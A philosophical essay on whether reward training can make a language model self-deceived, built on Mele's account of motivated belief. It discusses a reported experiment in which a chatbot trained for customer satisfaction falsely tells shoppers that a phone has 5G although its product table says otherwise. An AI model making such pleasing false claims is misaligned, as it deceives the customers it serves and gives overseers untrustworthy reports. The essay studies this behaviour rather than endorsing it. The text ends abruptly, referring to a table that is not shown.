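# The motive in self-deception, and whether training reward gives a language model one

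## Self-deception, rewarded language models and the argument that connects them

Self-deception means acquiring or keeping a false belief against one's own evidence because of a motive, which is something the believer wants, fears or cares about. Moralists worried about it long before psychologists studied it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler warned in his sermons that it lets people do serious wrong without being aware of it. Philosophers still disagree about almost every part of the definition, including whether the self-deceiver believes the falsehood.

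Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by rewarding answers that people like. A model trained this way may give a pleasing false answer even though it still contains information about the true one. Such a model might be self-deceived, or it might just be wrong or dishonest in some more ordinary way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a standard example of self-deception in humans. Allison believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties, although most of the evidence available to her points the other way. She misreads this evidence because she wants her daughter to be free of such difficulties, or fears that she isn't, and the false belief satisfies the desire or quiets the fear. Without the desire or the fear, she would presumably have reached the right answer from the same evidence.

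The other case comes from an experiment. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, set up a simulated online shop in which a chatbot advises customers who are choosing between three products. The chatbot's input includes a table of eight attributes for each product, and the customer cannot see this table. Smartphones are among the products, and 5G support is among a smartphone's attributes; the table can list it as present, as absent, or leave it unspecified. Suppose that a customer insists on 5G, and that the table lists the cheapest phone as lacking it. After training for customer satisfaction, the chatbot is much more likely to tell the customer that the phone has 5G, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up with the same shop. (The example that they print in *RLHS* has a television in place of the phone, and the false claim is that it has 8K resolution.)

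The two cases look alike because in each there was evidence for the truth, but the answer given was a welcome falsehood. They also differ in two ways that will matter. Allison's belief comforts her, whereas the chatbot's claim pleases someone else. Allison also believes what she says about her daughter, while the chatbot may have produced a sentence without believing it.

### Why many philosophers dropped the intention to deceive

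The obvious way to understand self-deception, as lying to oneself, leads to two paradoxes. A liar believes the truth and intends somebody else to believe something false. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, shows the problem with one person doing both through the example of a businesswoman whose firm is failing, but who believes that it will soon make a profit and even takes out a loan. She must believe that the firm will fail, as the deceiver, and that it won't, as the deceived. Holding both beliefs at once seems impossible, and philosophers call this the static paradox. The dynamic paradox is about the process. To fool herself on purpose, she would have to know what she was doing, and a trick doesn't work on someone who knows that it is a trick.

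Some philosophers maintain that self-deception is intentional but divide the deceiver. The division can be between earlier and later selves, as when an official destroys the records of her crimes, plants false ones, forgets that she did so, and a year later sincerely believes her forgeries. This is coherent, but most self-deception involves no such preparation. Donald Davidson divided the mind itself, with a boundary that keeps the conflicting beliefs apart. This avoids the contradiction but gives a rather strange picture of the mind, and even philosophers who think self-deception is intentional would now prefer to do without special partitions.

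The more popular response is to deny that self-deception has to be intentional. If Sam mishears the forecast and tells Joan that tomorrow will be sunny, he has deceived her, in a thin sense, without meaning to. Perhaps people can deceive themselves without meaning to as well. Their motive would then distinguish them from people who are merely mistaken. Alfred Mele has worked out this view in the most detail and listed conditions that together suffice for self-deception. He gives the example of Sid, a student in love with his classmate Roz. When Roz refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, Sid decides that she is playing hard to get. If he hadn't wanted her to love him, he would easily have recognised a refusal.

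Theories of this kind, called motivated-bias accounts here, require motivated mishandling of evidence but no plan to deceive. Some critics complain that Mele has described wishful thinking and left out the deception, but Van Leeuwen reports that most theorists now deny that self-deception requires an intention to deceive. This makes the question about language models worth asking, because it would be enough to find something that distorts a chatbot's handling of evidence the way Sid's desire distorts his, even if the chatbot has no plan to fool itself.

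### How developers make a language model and reward it

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers have the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of writing. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that came next gets a little more probability. The model learns a great deal about the world this way, because facts help with prediction. But it is trained to predict what people write, whether or not it is true, and after this stage it is a text predictor that may well continue a question with more questions.

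Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers usually begin by having the model imitate good sample answers. Then they collect preference comparisons: a judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices they train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer that judges pick. The score is the reward. In the last step the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (A common shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant from the comparisons themselves.)

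In this procedure, the assistant normally never reads its score. The training algorithm uses the score to alter the parameters, and only the altered parameters remain after training. So when people speak of a model "wanting reward", they may mean the score itself or whatever changes it produced in the parameters.

The other is that the reward depends on how an answer looks to the judge. In Liang and colleagues' shop experiment, the judge was a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played a customer who had consulted the chatbots of two stores and had to choose the more satisfactory service. The experimenters used 10,000 such comparisons for training. They also checked the model's choices against those of people, using ten scenarios with thirty participants each. The model matched the majority every time, which is reassuring, though ten scenarios are not many. In the version that trained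 for immediate satisfaction, the simulated customer saw the prices, its own requirement and the two conversations, but not the table. A false "yes, this phone has 5G" therefore looked just like a true one, and better than an honest "no". A scoring scheme can similarly favour confidence if a guess sometimes earns points and an admission of ignorance never does.

### Internal knowledge, and whether models believe anything

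Anyone who claims that a trained model suppresses what it knows needs evidence of what it knows beyond its answer. One possible source is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before their answer. Researchers already describe this text in terms used for human irrationality. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, write of "motivated reasoning" in models trained by reinforcement learning. But a chain of thought is also text from the model, so researchers need to check whether it reflects the process that determines the answer.

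A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a sentence. To build a probe for truth, a researcher records the activations for many statements already known to be true or false, then trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. If it also sorts new statements correctly, the activations carry information about truth, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

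One can also question the model again in a different way, without using a probe. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues gave the model a forced choice, asking whether an option had the feature and requiring a single digit for yes or no. They took the probability of the reply as a measure of the model's "internal belief" and compared it with what the chatbot had told the customer. They concede that such probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The model is also still answering a question, so training could in principle distort this reply too.

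"Internal knowledge" means information about the truth that someone can recover from a model's internal states or by asking it in other ways. This definition is deliberately weak, so a model can have internal knowledge without believing anything. Philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a quick argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that models know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief, one that is true and especially well supported. But a state can represent the world without being a belief. Nothing has gone wrong when someone imagines something false, whereas a false belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it does its owner some good, for instance by making her more confident in the kitchen. Anyone who ascribes beliefs to a model therefore has to find states in it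 that are defective when false, and finding representations isn't enough.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also questions whether a model's representations are stable enough to be beliefs. Beliefs combine with desires to guide behaviour, and a representation that guides the answer to one wording of a question but not to another may not guide behaviour enough to count as a belief. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks that optimists and pessimists have reached a stalemate over such questions, and argues for the more modest claim that internal representations partly drive what models do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, find that researchers try to infer models' beliefs from activations and behaviour without a rigorous account of what a belief in a model would be, and propose conditions that a belief-like representation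 should meet.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) tries to get past the stalemate by treating it as a question about prediction. It infers a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interprets it as a degree of belief, and tests whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the quantity predicts responses well enough that "belief" is a useful description. This is some evidence that these models have beliefs, though it directly supports only the claim that the word is useful to an observer. Predictability also tends to rise with capability, so the finding gives less support for ascribing beliefs to small models like the chatbots in the shop, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which have seven and eight billion parameters.

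### The argument in five premises

The case for calling a model like the shopping chatbot self-deceived runs as follows.

1. Motivated mishandling of one's evidence that produces a false belief is self-deception.
2. Reward for pleasing or confident answers biases a model towards such answers.
3. That reward is, or installs, a functional motive: a state that does a motive's causal work, whether or not anything is felt.
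4. The bias reaches what the model believes, and not only what it says.
5. The model's own information favours the truth.

Conclusion: reward-shaped suppression of internal knowledge is self-deception.

Premise 1 summarizes the motivated-bias account. Anyone who thinks self-deception requires an intention to deceive will reject this premise, whatever the experiments find. According to the remaining premises, a rewarded model fits the description in premise 1, and each of them matches a feature of Allison's case. Her evidence pointed to learning difficulties (premise 5), but she came to believe the opposite (premise 4). Her reading of the evidence was biased towards the answer she hoped for (premise 2), and her hope caused that bias (premise 3).

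Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos light has a flattering bias but no motive. Premise 3 claims that a rewarded model is more like Sid than like the scale. The words "is, or installs" allow two ways for this to be true. The reward itself might serve as the motive, since it would explain why the answers are biased as they are. Or training might leave a lasting state in the parameters, something like a disposition to please, which then affects how the model treats the evidence each time it answers.

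Without premise 4, the chatbot could be like a salesman who knows that the phone has no 5G. But how much the premise requires depends on one's theory of self-deception. Robert Audi holds that self-deceivers unconsciously know the truth and only avow the falsehood, meaning that they sincerely present it as their view. On a theory like his, a change in what the model avows might be enough to satisfy the premise, if something in a model can count as sincerity.

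Premises 4 and 5 also have to be true of the same answer at the same time. This is easy to picture in the shop, because the table stays in the chatbot's input whatever the chatbot comes to believe about the phone, much as Allison's evidence stays available to her. But when the model learned a fact in pre-training, the information that favours the truth and the belief that reward is supposed to have corrupted are both stored in the same parameters. The argument then works only if training changes the belief and leaves the information in place.

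## The motivational condition: what it adds to error and inconsistency

Under Premise 1, motivated mishandling of evidence is self-deception when it produces a false belief. This leaves open how a motive has to affect the handling of the evidence, and how the result differs from an ordinary mistake. Mele (2012) addresses both questions with six conditions in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*

*The irrational project* (Griffioen, 2010) imagines a neurologist called Parker, an expert on Parkinson's disease. His hands shake except when he uses them deliberately. He stumbles over nothing, has begun to shuffle his feet, and knows that the disease runs in his family. He would recognise these warning signs in a patient, but he says, wrongly, that his own symptoms are due to heavy stress at work.

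### Six conditions for entering self-deception

According to Mele, a person enters self-deception in acquiring a belief if all of the following are true.

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats data that bear on the belief, or seem to, in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and causes it nondeviantly, which means roughly in the normal way and not by a fluke.
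4. The data that the person has at the time support the opposite belief better.
5. The person consciously believes that there is a significant chance that the opposite is true.
6. The belief comes from reflective, critical reasoning, which the person wrongly regards as properly directed.

Mele (1998) proposed conditions 1 to 4 in *Real Self-Deception*, and he added 5 and 6 in 2012 to meet objections. He claims only that the conditions are jointly sufficient, which means that anyone who meets all six is self-deceived, but someone who misses one may be too. So showing that a chatbot fails one condition doesn't show that it isn't self-deceived.

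Mele requires the belief to be false because of what the word "deceived" means. If Parker really were only stressed, his reasoning would be just as bad, but he wouldn't be deceived about his health.

Parker also clearly meets the requirement about the balance of evidence, since his symptoms and family history make Parkinson's more likely than stress. But Mele doesn't think self-deception always requires a person's evidence to count against the belief. He describes Betty, who works for a political candidate and hopes the rumours of his sexism are untrue. She combs his voting record for signs of good conduct and asks people in her own campaign office about him, and misses weighty evidence that was easy to find. The evidence she ends up with may well favour the candidate, but only because her hope influenced where she looked, so Mele would still call her self-deceived.

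To meet condition 5, Parker must consciously suspect that he has the disease. Mele added it because several philosophers think that self-deception always involves some tension, such as a nagging doubt. He disagrees, and would count an untroubled Parker as self-deceived too. Lynch (2012), in *On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception*, accepts that the tension is characteristic and attributes it to the fact that self-deceivers often don't fully convince themselves. Suppose that impartial doctors with Parker's evidence would be 90% confident that he is ill, but Parker is only 50% confident because he wants to be well. Lynch would call this self-deception, even though Parker doesn't quite believe that he is healthy. Lynch's account would be easier to apply to language models, because researchers often measure a model's confidence as a probability.

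Condition 6 applies to Parker if he thinks he weighed his symptoms as a doctor should, when in fact his wish to be well was guiding his judgment.

### How a desire biases the handling of evidence

The condition depends mostly on the phrase "motivationally biased". Lynch takes Mele to mean that the person treats the data in a biased way, and that a desire or preference about whether the belief is true causes this bias in an appropriate way. Fear and other emotions may also cause it. Mele describes several forms of the bias.

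A desire can make someone misread evidence. Rex, an academic, hopes that a journal was wrong to reject his article. He reads the referees' comments and decides that the referees misunderstood two complex points. A few days later, in a more impartial mood, he can see that they were right. Rex only discounts the unwelcome evidence, whereas Sid took Roz's refusals as signs that she loved him.

Attention can also be selective. Beth is twelve, and her father has recently died. She would like to have been his favourite child, so she lingers over photographs and memories in which he dotes on her and turns away from those that feature her brothers. She comes to believe that she was the favourite, although the family albums show plainly that he preferred the boys' company. Betty's search for evidence about her candidate is selective gathering, which, unlike selective attention, affects which evidence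 a person has.

One person can deceive himself in several ways. Mele imagines a husband whose wife has started to come home late about twice a week, and whose friend has seen her at a theatre with a Mr Jones. The husband reasons that she would hide an affair, so if she meets Jones in public, they must not be having one. He asks her for an explanation, and may help her by suggesting an acceptable one. He might even set out to investigate impartially and find only the reassuring evidence. He had good grounds for trusting her for years, so he deceives himself by keeping an old belief rather than acquiring a new one. Mele's conditions cover only acquiring a belief, but he accepts that people also enter self-deception by keeping one.

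Beth prefers some photographs to others because looking at them is pleasant. Misreading a referee's report isn't pleasant in itself, so Mele explains how Rex's hope produces the misreading by appealing to biases that affect even people who have no stake in the answer. People notice and remember vivid information more than dull information. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic). When they test a hypothesis, they look for confirming instances more than disconfirming ones (the confirmation bias).

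A desire can trigger these biases. Because Rex hopes that the referees were wrong, that hypothesis occurs to him and he tests it. The ordinary tendency to look for confirming evidence then explains much of why he comes to believe it. His hope can also make favourable details stand out, which makes them easier to recall. Rex need not intend to believe anything in particular, or even notice that the evidence is against him.

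On this account, motivated and unmotivated bias can work through the same mental processes. A bias is motivated if a desire triggers or sustains it, which the faulty reasoning alone doesn't show. Lynch discusses Mele's test for such cases, which considers how other people would judge the same data if they were just as capable, thought about the question at least as hard, and didn't care about the answer. If clearly more of them would reject the belief than accept it, the believer's judgement was probably biased. If the only relevant difference between them and the believer is the desire, then the desire is responsible for the bias.

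For Parker, the test would mean showing an anonymous copy of his file to other neurologists. If most of them diagnosed Parkinson's, that would be good evidence against his reasoning. But it would suggest that his desire was the cause only if he didn't differ from them in some other way, such as having recently treated a patient whose tremor really did come from stress. The test would also miss an error that neurologists generally make, because they would make it too.

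### The same false belief without the motive

We can isolate what the motive contributes by keeping Parker's false belief and removing the motive. Griffioen does something similar when she goes through the ways he might be ignorant, compelled or biased.

Suppose first that Parker has two conflicting beliefs that he has never considered together. He teaches students that this combination of symptoms usually means Parkinson's, but he thinks his own symptoms come from stress. He has been busy and hasn't applied the lecture to himself. His belief about stress goes against his evidence, but no desire has kept him from connecting the two beliefs. If a student asked whether the lecture applied to him, he would conclude that he probably has Parkinson's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even believing something and also believing its negation is strange but possible, as long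 as one doesn't believe the two together. On Mele's view, self-deception doesn't require such a contradiction, since Rex never believes that the referees were right until his self-deception is over. A language model that gives conflicting answers to two wordings of one question may therefore be inconsistent without being self-deceived.

Parker might instead lack the evidence. Perhaps nobody has told him about the family history and he hasn't noticed the shuffling, so stress is a reasonable guess. He then has neither the motive nor the contrary evidence, and telling him the facts would probably correct him. But if he had avoided asking his mother about her illness because he was hoping for the best, he would be much more like Betty.

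Self-deception is harder to distinguish from a case where Parker has all the evidence but handles it badly for some other reason. Last week he treated a man whose alarming tremor turned out to come from stress. The case is still vivid, so stress is the first explanation he thinks of, and he then looks for facts that confirm it. He ends up with a false belief, against his evidence, because he treated the data in a biased way. A hope can trigger the same process, but it didn't here, and he would have made the same mistake about a stranger. Psychologists call such biases "cold". Mele gives an example in which the lack of a motive is particularly clear, because people presumably don't care what the answer is. They tend to think that many more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter.

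People also confabulate, which means they make up an explanation without realising it. Suppose a colleague asks Parker why his hands shake. He has never thought about it, but "stress" comes to him at once and he believes it as he says it. If he only needed something to say, and another plausible answer would have served equally well, then no motive favoured this falsehood over the truth. If he seized on stress because the alternative frightened him, he was also deceiving himself. Likewise, when a chatbot gives a fluent but false account of why it answered as it did, the false account alone isn't evidence of a motive.

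A person can also resist correction without deceiving himself. In one of Griffioen's versions, Parker has anosognosia, a condition that leaves patients unable to recognise their own illness, and he denies that he is ill no matter what evidence people show him. He resists correction more firmly than most self-deceivers do, but he isn't competent to avoid the error, and his wishes may play no part in it.

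### When a desire causes a false belief by accident

These errors don't become self-deception just because a desire helped cause the false belief. For example, a doctor might tell a woman on Monday that a first test suggests a serious illness. On Friday the result of a second test is ready at the clinic. She badly wants good news, drives there too fast and crashes, and the concussion erases her memory of the week. She wakes up believing she is healthy, as she did before Monday. The belief is false, and she wanted it to be true. That desire also helped cause it, since she wouldn't have crashed otherwise.

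She isn't self-deceived. Her desire made her press the accelerator, but it never affected how she treated the evidence about her health, so the case fails condition 2. It fails condition 4 as well, because she has lost the evidence.

A variation on Parker's story meets all of the original four conditions except nondeviance. Hoping to be well, Parker goes to the library to look for articles that blame tremors on stress, and he skips the ones about Parkinson's. As he reaches for a promising volume, the shelf collapses on his head, and the injury leaves him with anosognosia, so he now believes that he is well. He gathered evidence in a motivationally biased way, this caused his false belief, and his symptoms and family history still count against it. But the search caused the belief through a blow to the head, and he would have ended up with the same belief if he had reached for a book on Parkinson's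 on the same shelf.

Mele says that specifying exactly what makes causation nondeviant is a difficult technical task, and he doesn't attempt it in the article. A rough test is to ask what would have happened if the person had had a different desire. If the woman had been hurrying to the clinic because she hoped for bad news, she would still have crashed and forgotten the week. If Rex hadn't cared about his article, he would probably have read the referees' comments correctly. The test is rough partly because people sometimes deceive themselves into believing what they don't want to be true. Even so, in self-deception the content of the motive should help to explain the content of the belief.

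Training could have accidental effects of this kind. Suppose that rewarding a chatbot for pleasing answers also happened to corrupt a stored fact, such as the boiling point of a solvent, where the wrong answer is no more pleasing than the right one. Reward would then have caused a false belief (if models have beliefs), but only by accident, as the woman's hope caused hers. The argument for self-deception works only if the model has falsehoods because they please people.

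### Wishful thinking and wilful ignorance

The motive can't separate self-deception from wishful thinking, because wishful thinkers have one too. Philosophers who think self-deception is intentional can say that wishful thinking lacks the intention. Mele, who doesn't think self-deception has to be intentional, suggests in *Real Self-Deception* that the difference may lie in the strength of the evidence against the belief. If Parker's only symptom were a slight tremor and he hopefully put it down to stress, that would be wishful thinking. It becomes self-deception when he also has the stumbling, the shuffling and the family history to explain away. The boundary is vague, and Mele has elsewhere questioned whether the two are mutually exclusive. Others locate the difference in the person's activity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dion Scott-Kakures holds that the self-deceiver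 willingly helps direct her own thinking, whereas the wishful thinker plays no such active, conscious role.

The same difference matters in the simulated shop. If the table had no entry for a phone's 5G support, and the chatbot came to believe that the phone had it because that answer pleases customers, the chatbot would at most resemble a wishful thinker. The belief goes against the chatbot's evidence, as premise 5 requires, only when the table lists 5G as absent.

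Wilful ignorance is different again. In its plainest form, a person suspects an unwelcome truth and deliberately avoids finding out. Parker might refuse a scan and say he would rather not know. He needn't have any false belief, so he may not be deceived about anything. Lynch argues in *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception* that the two are distinct psychological kinds, although people regularly assume that wilful ignorance is a kind of self-deception.

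The plain form is no problem for Mele, but Richard Holton used a more complicated one to argue that Mele's original four conditions are not sufficient for self-deception. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection, a person might acquire a false belief by treating the data in a motivationally biased way, yet know perfectly well what she is doing. She would readily admit that she ignores certain facts because they would undermine a belief she cherishes. Holton thinks she is wilfully ignorant and not self-deceived, because she makes no mistake about herself.

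Mele replied by adding condition 6, which he adapted from Scott-Kakures. Holton's candid woman doesn't meet it, because she doesn't regard her reasoning as properly directed. The condition also rules out Scott-Kakures's example of a hungry cat who mistakes a noise for the sound of food going into her bowl and runs to the room it came from. If cats have beliefs, her hunger has biased how she took in the evidence and given her a false belief, but few people would call her self-deceived.

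This reply defends the list but doesn't settle the underlying dispute. Mele says only that he has no objection to including the condition, not that self-deception requires it, so he can still hold that the candid woman deceives herself. Some critics also worry that requiring the condition would exclude people who never reflect on their reasons for believing things.

A strict requirement of this kind would be hard for a language model to meet. A chatbot that goes straight from the table to "yes, it has 5G" is more like the cat than like Parker. One that first writes out a chain of thought does something closer to reasoning, but to meet the requirement it would also have to wrongly take that reasoning to be properly directed.

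### Whether self-deception needs a motive at all

Some philosophers think self-deception doesn't require a motive. In *How do we deceive ourselves?*, Patten (2003) argues that people's mistakes about their own reasons for acting often come about in much the same way as their mistakes about other people's reasons. Our preconceptions about ourselves influence how we interpret our own actions, just as stereotypes influence how we interpret the actions of others. On this view, a self-deceived person believes what she expects to believe about herself, whether or not she wants it to be true.

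Mele has an example that would suit this view, though he uses it for another purpose. Ann enrols in law school because she believes her parents would love her if she were a successful lawyer, but she thinks she is doing it only because she wants to be a lawyer. A desire explains why she enrolled, but it doesn't follow that a desire also explains her false belief about why she did. Perhaps she has always thought of herself as independent and interpreted her behaviour accordingly. Many people would still say that Ann is deceiving herself.

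Expectation is easier to distinguish from desire when a person's self-image is unflattering. A man convinced that he is selfish may help a neighbour out of kindness and conclude that he did it to look good. His low opinion of himself seems to explain this belief well enough, without appeal to a hidden wish to hold it.

Mele's own account also gives Patten's position some support. If a hope and a vivid memory can distort Parker's thinking through the same process and leave him with the same belief, it can seem arbitrary to call only one result self-deception. Besides the six conditions, Mele offers a looser starting point for a definition, on which people enter self-deception if they acquire a false belief in "a suitably biased way". He leaves others to work out which kinds of bias are suitable, and Patten can be read as proposing that some cold biases are.

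If an unmotivated bias in one's own thinking were enough for self-deception, then everyone who misjudges how many words begin with "r" would be self-deceived, and so would a gambler who thinks a run of losses makes a win more likely. Most errors of reasoning originate in the person who makes them, so self-deception would just mean self-caused error. Philosophers who require an intention to deceive could still tell the two apart, but the motivated-bias account doesn't require that intention, so it needs the motive to distinguish them.

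Patten could answer that he means only mistakes about oneself, which would exclude the gambler and the letter "r". This stops the collapse, but it seems to change the subject. "Self-deception" can mean deception about oneself or deception by oneself. Ann is mistaken about herself, while Sid is mistaken about Roz, and his mistake is self-deception because his own desire played a part in it. Patten has a good case that people can be badly wrong about their own motives without wanting to be. That doesn't show that Sid's kind of error can occur without a motive, and the argument about language models relies on Sid's kind.

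The choice is partly about how to use a word, but it affects what the argument could establish. If cold bias were enough for self-deception, the argument would not need premise 3, the claim that reward is or installs a functional motive. A chatbot with a false belief that went against its own information would count as self-deceived if any systematic bias had produced the belief, even one that came from the frequency of certain phrases in its pre-training text and had nothing to do with reward.

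## Which states can be the motive

Premise 3 is that a rewarded model has a functional motive, so we need to know which states can be the motive when people deceive themselves. The standard examples involve a simple desire, such as Allison's desire for her daughter to have no learning difficulties. But some philosophers think the motive is a desire to hold the belief, or anxiety that the belief relieves, or emotion more generally. Others appeal to the fact that people often dread one kind of mistake more than the opposite one.

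An insecure, jealous husband believes on flimsy evidence that his wife is having an affair. He is wrong, and he doesn't want her to be having one. Cases like this are part of why philosophers have looked beyond simple desires for the motive in self-deception. In *Self-Deception Unmasked*, Mele (2000) calls self-deception "straight" when people believe something they want to be true, and "twisted" when, like the husband, they believe something they want to be false and don't also want to be true.

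Simple desires also raise what José Luis Bermúdez calls the selectivity problem, which is to explain why a strong desire biases belief on some occasions and not on others. People want many things to be true without being at all inclined to believe them. For example, someone who longs to be rich doesn't usually conclude that he is.

### Wanting something to be true

Mele describes an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that provides good evidence that desire influences belief. Seventy-five female and eighty-six male undergraduates read an article claiming that caffeine endangered women by causing a breast disease that was associated, in its advanced stages, with cancer. They then rated how convinced they were on a six-point scale. Women who were heavy consumers of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who were light consumers. Among the men, whom the article didn't threaten,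 heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones.

Everyone had read the same article, but only the women who consumed a lot of caffeine had much to fear from it. Mele thinks it plausible that these women were less convinced because they wanted their habit to be harmless. They may have read the article more critically than the others did, or less carefully. The women had chosen their own coffee habits, so the heavy and light consumers could have differed in other ways. Perhaps the heavy consumers had drunk coffee for years without trouble and reasonably took this as evidence that it was safe. But then they should presumably have been sceptical of milder warnings as well, and in a study where the reported hazards were modest, they were no less convinced than the light consumers.

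A desire for something to be true can't directly explain why a jealous husband believes his wife is having an affair. He wants her to be faithful, so the desire should have made him too trusting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Pears suggested that such a husband has an ulterior desire to keep rivals away and preserve the relationship, and that believing in an affair serves this desire by keeping him vigilant.

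This may be true of some jealous husbands. But Mele and Ariela Lazar doubt that we can always find an ulterior desire, or that we need one. Saying that the husband intends to deceive himself wouldn't help much either. Philosophers who take that view usually suppose that the intention serves a desire to have the belief, so they would have to explain why he wants a belief that makes him miserable.

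### Wanting to believe it

Dana Nelkin thinks the motive for self-deception is always a desire to believe something, and that one can want to believe something without wanting it to be true. For example, a man on his way to work might want to believe that he has left a burner on, because the belief would send him home to check, even though he doesn't want the burner to be on. Similarly, the jealous husband may well want to believe in the affair because the belief keeps him watchful. Nelkin can then say that the same kind of desire motivates both straight and twisted cases, which differ only in whether the person also wants the belief to be true.

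Mele objects that Nelkin's account is too restrictive. A person might arrive at an unwelcome belief simply because he wants not to be wrong about the welcome one, which isn't a desire to have any particular belief. Anna Elisabetta Galeotti worries that the account makes self-deceivers almost incoherent, because they seem to want a belief whether or not it is true. She finds such a desire absurd even if it is unconscious.

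Galeotti's objection seems too strong for the man with the stove, who has an intelligible reason to want the belief. But he doesn't need it. If he wants to be sure that the burner is off, a suspicion is enough reason to go home. The husband could also keep watch without being convinced.

Nelkin's account does somewhat better on selectivity. The man who longs to be rich may have no desire to believe that he is, since he would then spend money he doesn't have. But people can also want a belief and fail to get it, as a widow may wish she could believe in an afterlife, because it would comfort her, and still not do so. The account doesn't explain why her desire has no effect when the husband's does.

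It would also set a high standard for language models, because a chatbot would need a state directed at its own beliefs, and a state that favoured pleased customers or confident answers wouldn't be enough.

### Anxiety and other emotions

Mark Johnston and Annette Barnes think self-deception reduces anxiety. For example, Allison is anxious that her daughter may have learning difficulties, and she calms herself by believing otherwise. She doesn't need to intend this. The relief the belief brings explains why she reads the evidence as she does.

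The stove is one of Barnes's examples of an unwelcome belief that can bring relief. Someone anxious about a fire comes to believe that she has left a burner on. This is unpleasant at first, but it makes her check, and then she can relax. The jealous husband is harder to explain in this way. His belief makes him more anxious, and checking may not help, because he can't prove that his wife has never had an affair. The account is also difficult to test, because a theorist can suggest a hidden anxiety for almost any belief. A defender could say, for example, that the husband's belief relieves a fear of being made to look a fool.

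Anxiety partly solves the selectivity problem. If the motive is anxiety, a person who very much wants to win a raffle may show no bias, because they may not feel anxious about it. But many people who are anxious about a medical test accept a bad result.

Lazar appeals to emotion without looking for a further goal that the belief serves. On a view of this kind, the husband's jealousy makes a late return or an unexplained phone call stand out, and he believes the worst, even though the belief may do him no good. This account of his case is attractively simple, but it makes the emotion look less like a motive. If his football team's defeat had put him in a black mood, he might have become gloomy about his marriage in much the same way, but we would hardly say that the defeat gave him a motive for believing in an affair. Jealousy at least concerns his wife and involves caring whether she is faithful.

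More recent accounts describe how emotion might affect people's assessment of evidence. Federico Lauria and colleagues argue that motivation leads people to deceive themselves when the evidence is ambiguous, they react to it emotionally, and they doubt that they can cope with the threat it poses. Galeotti similarly argues that emotions filter evidence before the person consciously evaluates it. The jealous husband finds the evidence distressing and feels helpless, so his fear leads him to discount signs that his wife is faithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such accounts get some support from research on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and on "somatic markers", bodily signals such as a sinking feeling that warn people away from an option.

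These accounts answer the selectivity problem more fully. They predict little self-deception when the evidence is unambiguous or when the person thinks she can handle the bad news. Lauria and colleagues also think their account, like Mele's, can explain straight and twisted cases in the same way. *Straight and Twisted Self-Deception* (2016) counts both as self-deception but rejects Mele's single explanation of them.

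In *Emotion and Desire in Self-Deception*, Mele (2003) leaves open the possibility that emotions sometimes bias belief without motivation playing any part. If they do, and the result is self-deception, then the condition that self-deception be motivated holds only if emotions count as motives.

### The costs of being wrong

Mele's preferred explanation of the jealous husband comes from psychologists' work on how ordinary people test hypotheses. James Friedrich, and separately Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman, proposed that people mainly try to avoid errors that would be bad for them. Someone wondering whether p is true can go wrong by accepting p when it is false or by rejecting p when it is true, and one mistake is often worse for them than the other. Mele adopts a qualified version of the theory, on which people need less evidence for a belief if they wouldn't much mind holding it mistakenly.

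A standard rule from decision theory gives a simplified version of the idea. Let A be the cost of wrongly accepting p, and let R be the cost of wrongly rejecting it. If p has probability q, then accepting p has an expected cost of (1 − q) × A, since acceptance is a mistake only if p is false. Rejecting p has an expected cost of q × R. Accepting is the cheaper option when (1 − q) × A is less than q × R, which means that a person who follows the rule will

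accept p when its probability exceeds A / (A + R).

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Josh loves a gourmet chocolate, and no other chocolate gives him the same pleasure. He wants it to be untainted, meaning that its producer doesn't exploit farmers. If he wrongly believes that it is untainted, he loses little in his own view, so we can set that loss at 1. If he wrongly believes that it is tainted, he gives up his favourite chocolate for nothing, so we can set that loss at 9. His confidence threshold for accepting "untainted" is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two errors were equally bad for him, the threshold would be 50%.

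Now suppose Josh works for an organisation that promotes fair trade. He wants the chocolate to be untainted as much as before, but he would lose credibility if he were wrong about it. If this raises the harm of wrongly accepting "untainted" from 1 to 36, his threshold rises to 36 / (36 + 9), or 0.8, so 70% confidence would no longer be enough.

The same rule fits the jealous husband. For him, the worse mistake is to trust an unfaithful wife, because he would look a fool and miss the chance to protect the relationship from a rival. If we rate the harm of that mistake at 8 and the harm of wrongly suspecting a faithful wife at 2, his threshold for believing in an affair is 0.2. A more secure husband might reverse the ratings because he thinks a false suspicion would do more damage. The table shows what each person would do if the hypothesis had a probability of 0.3.

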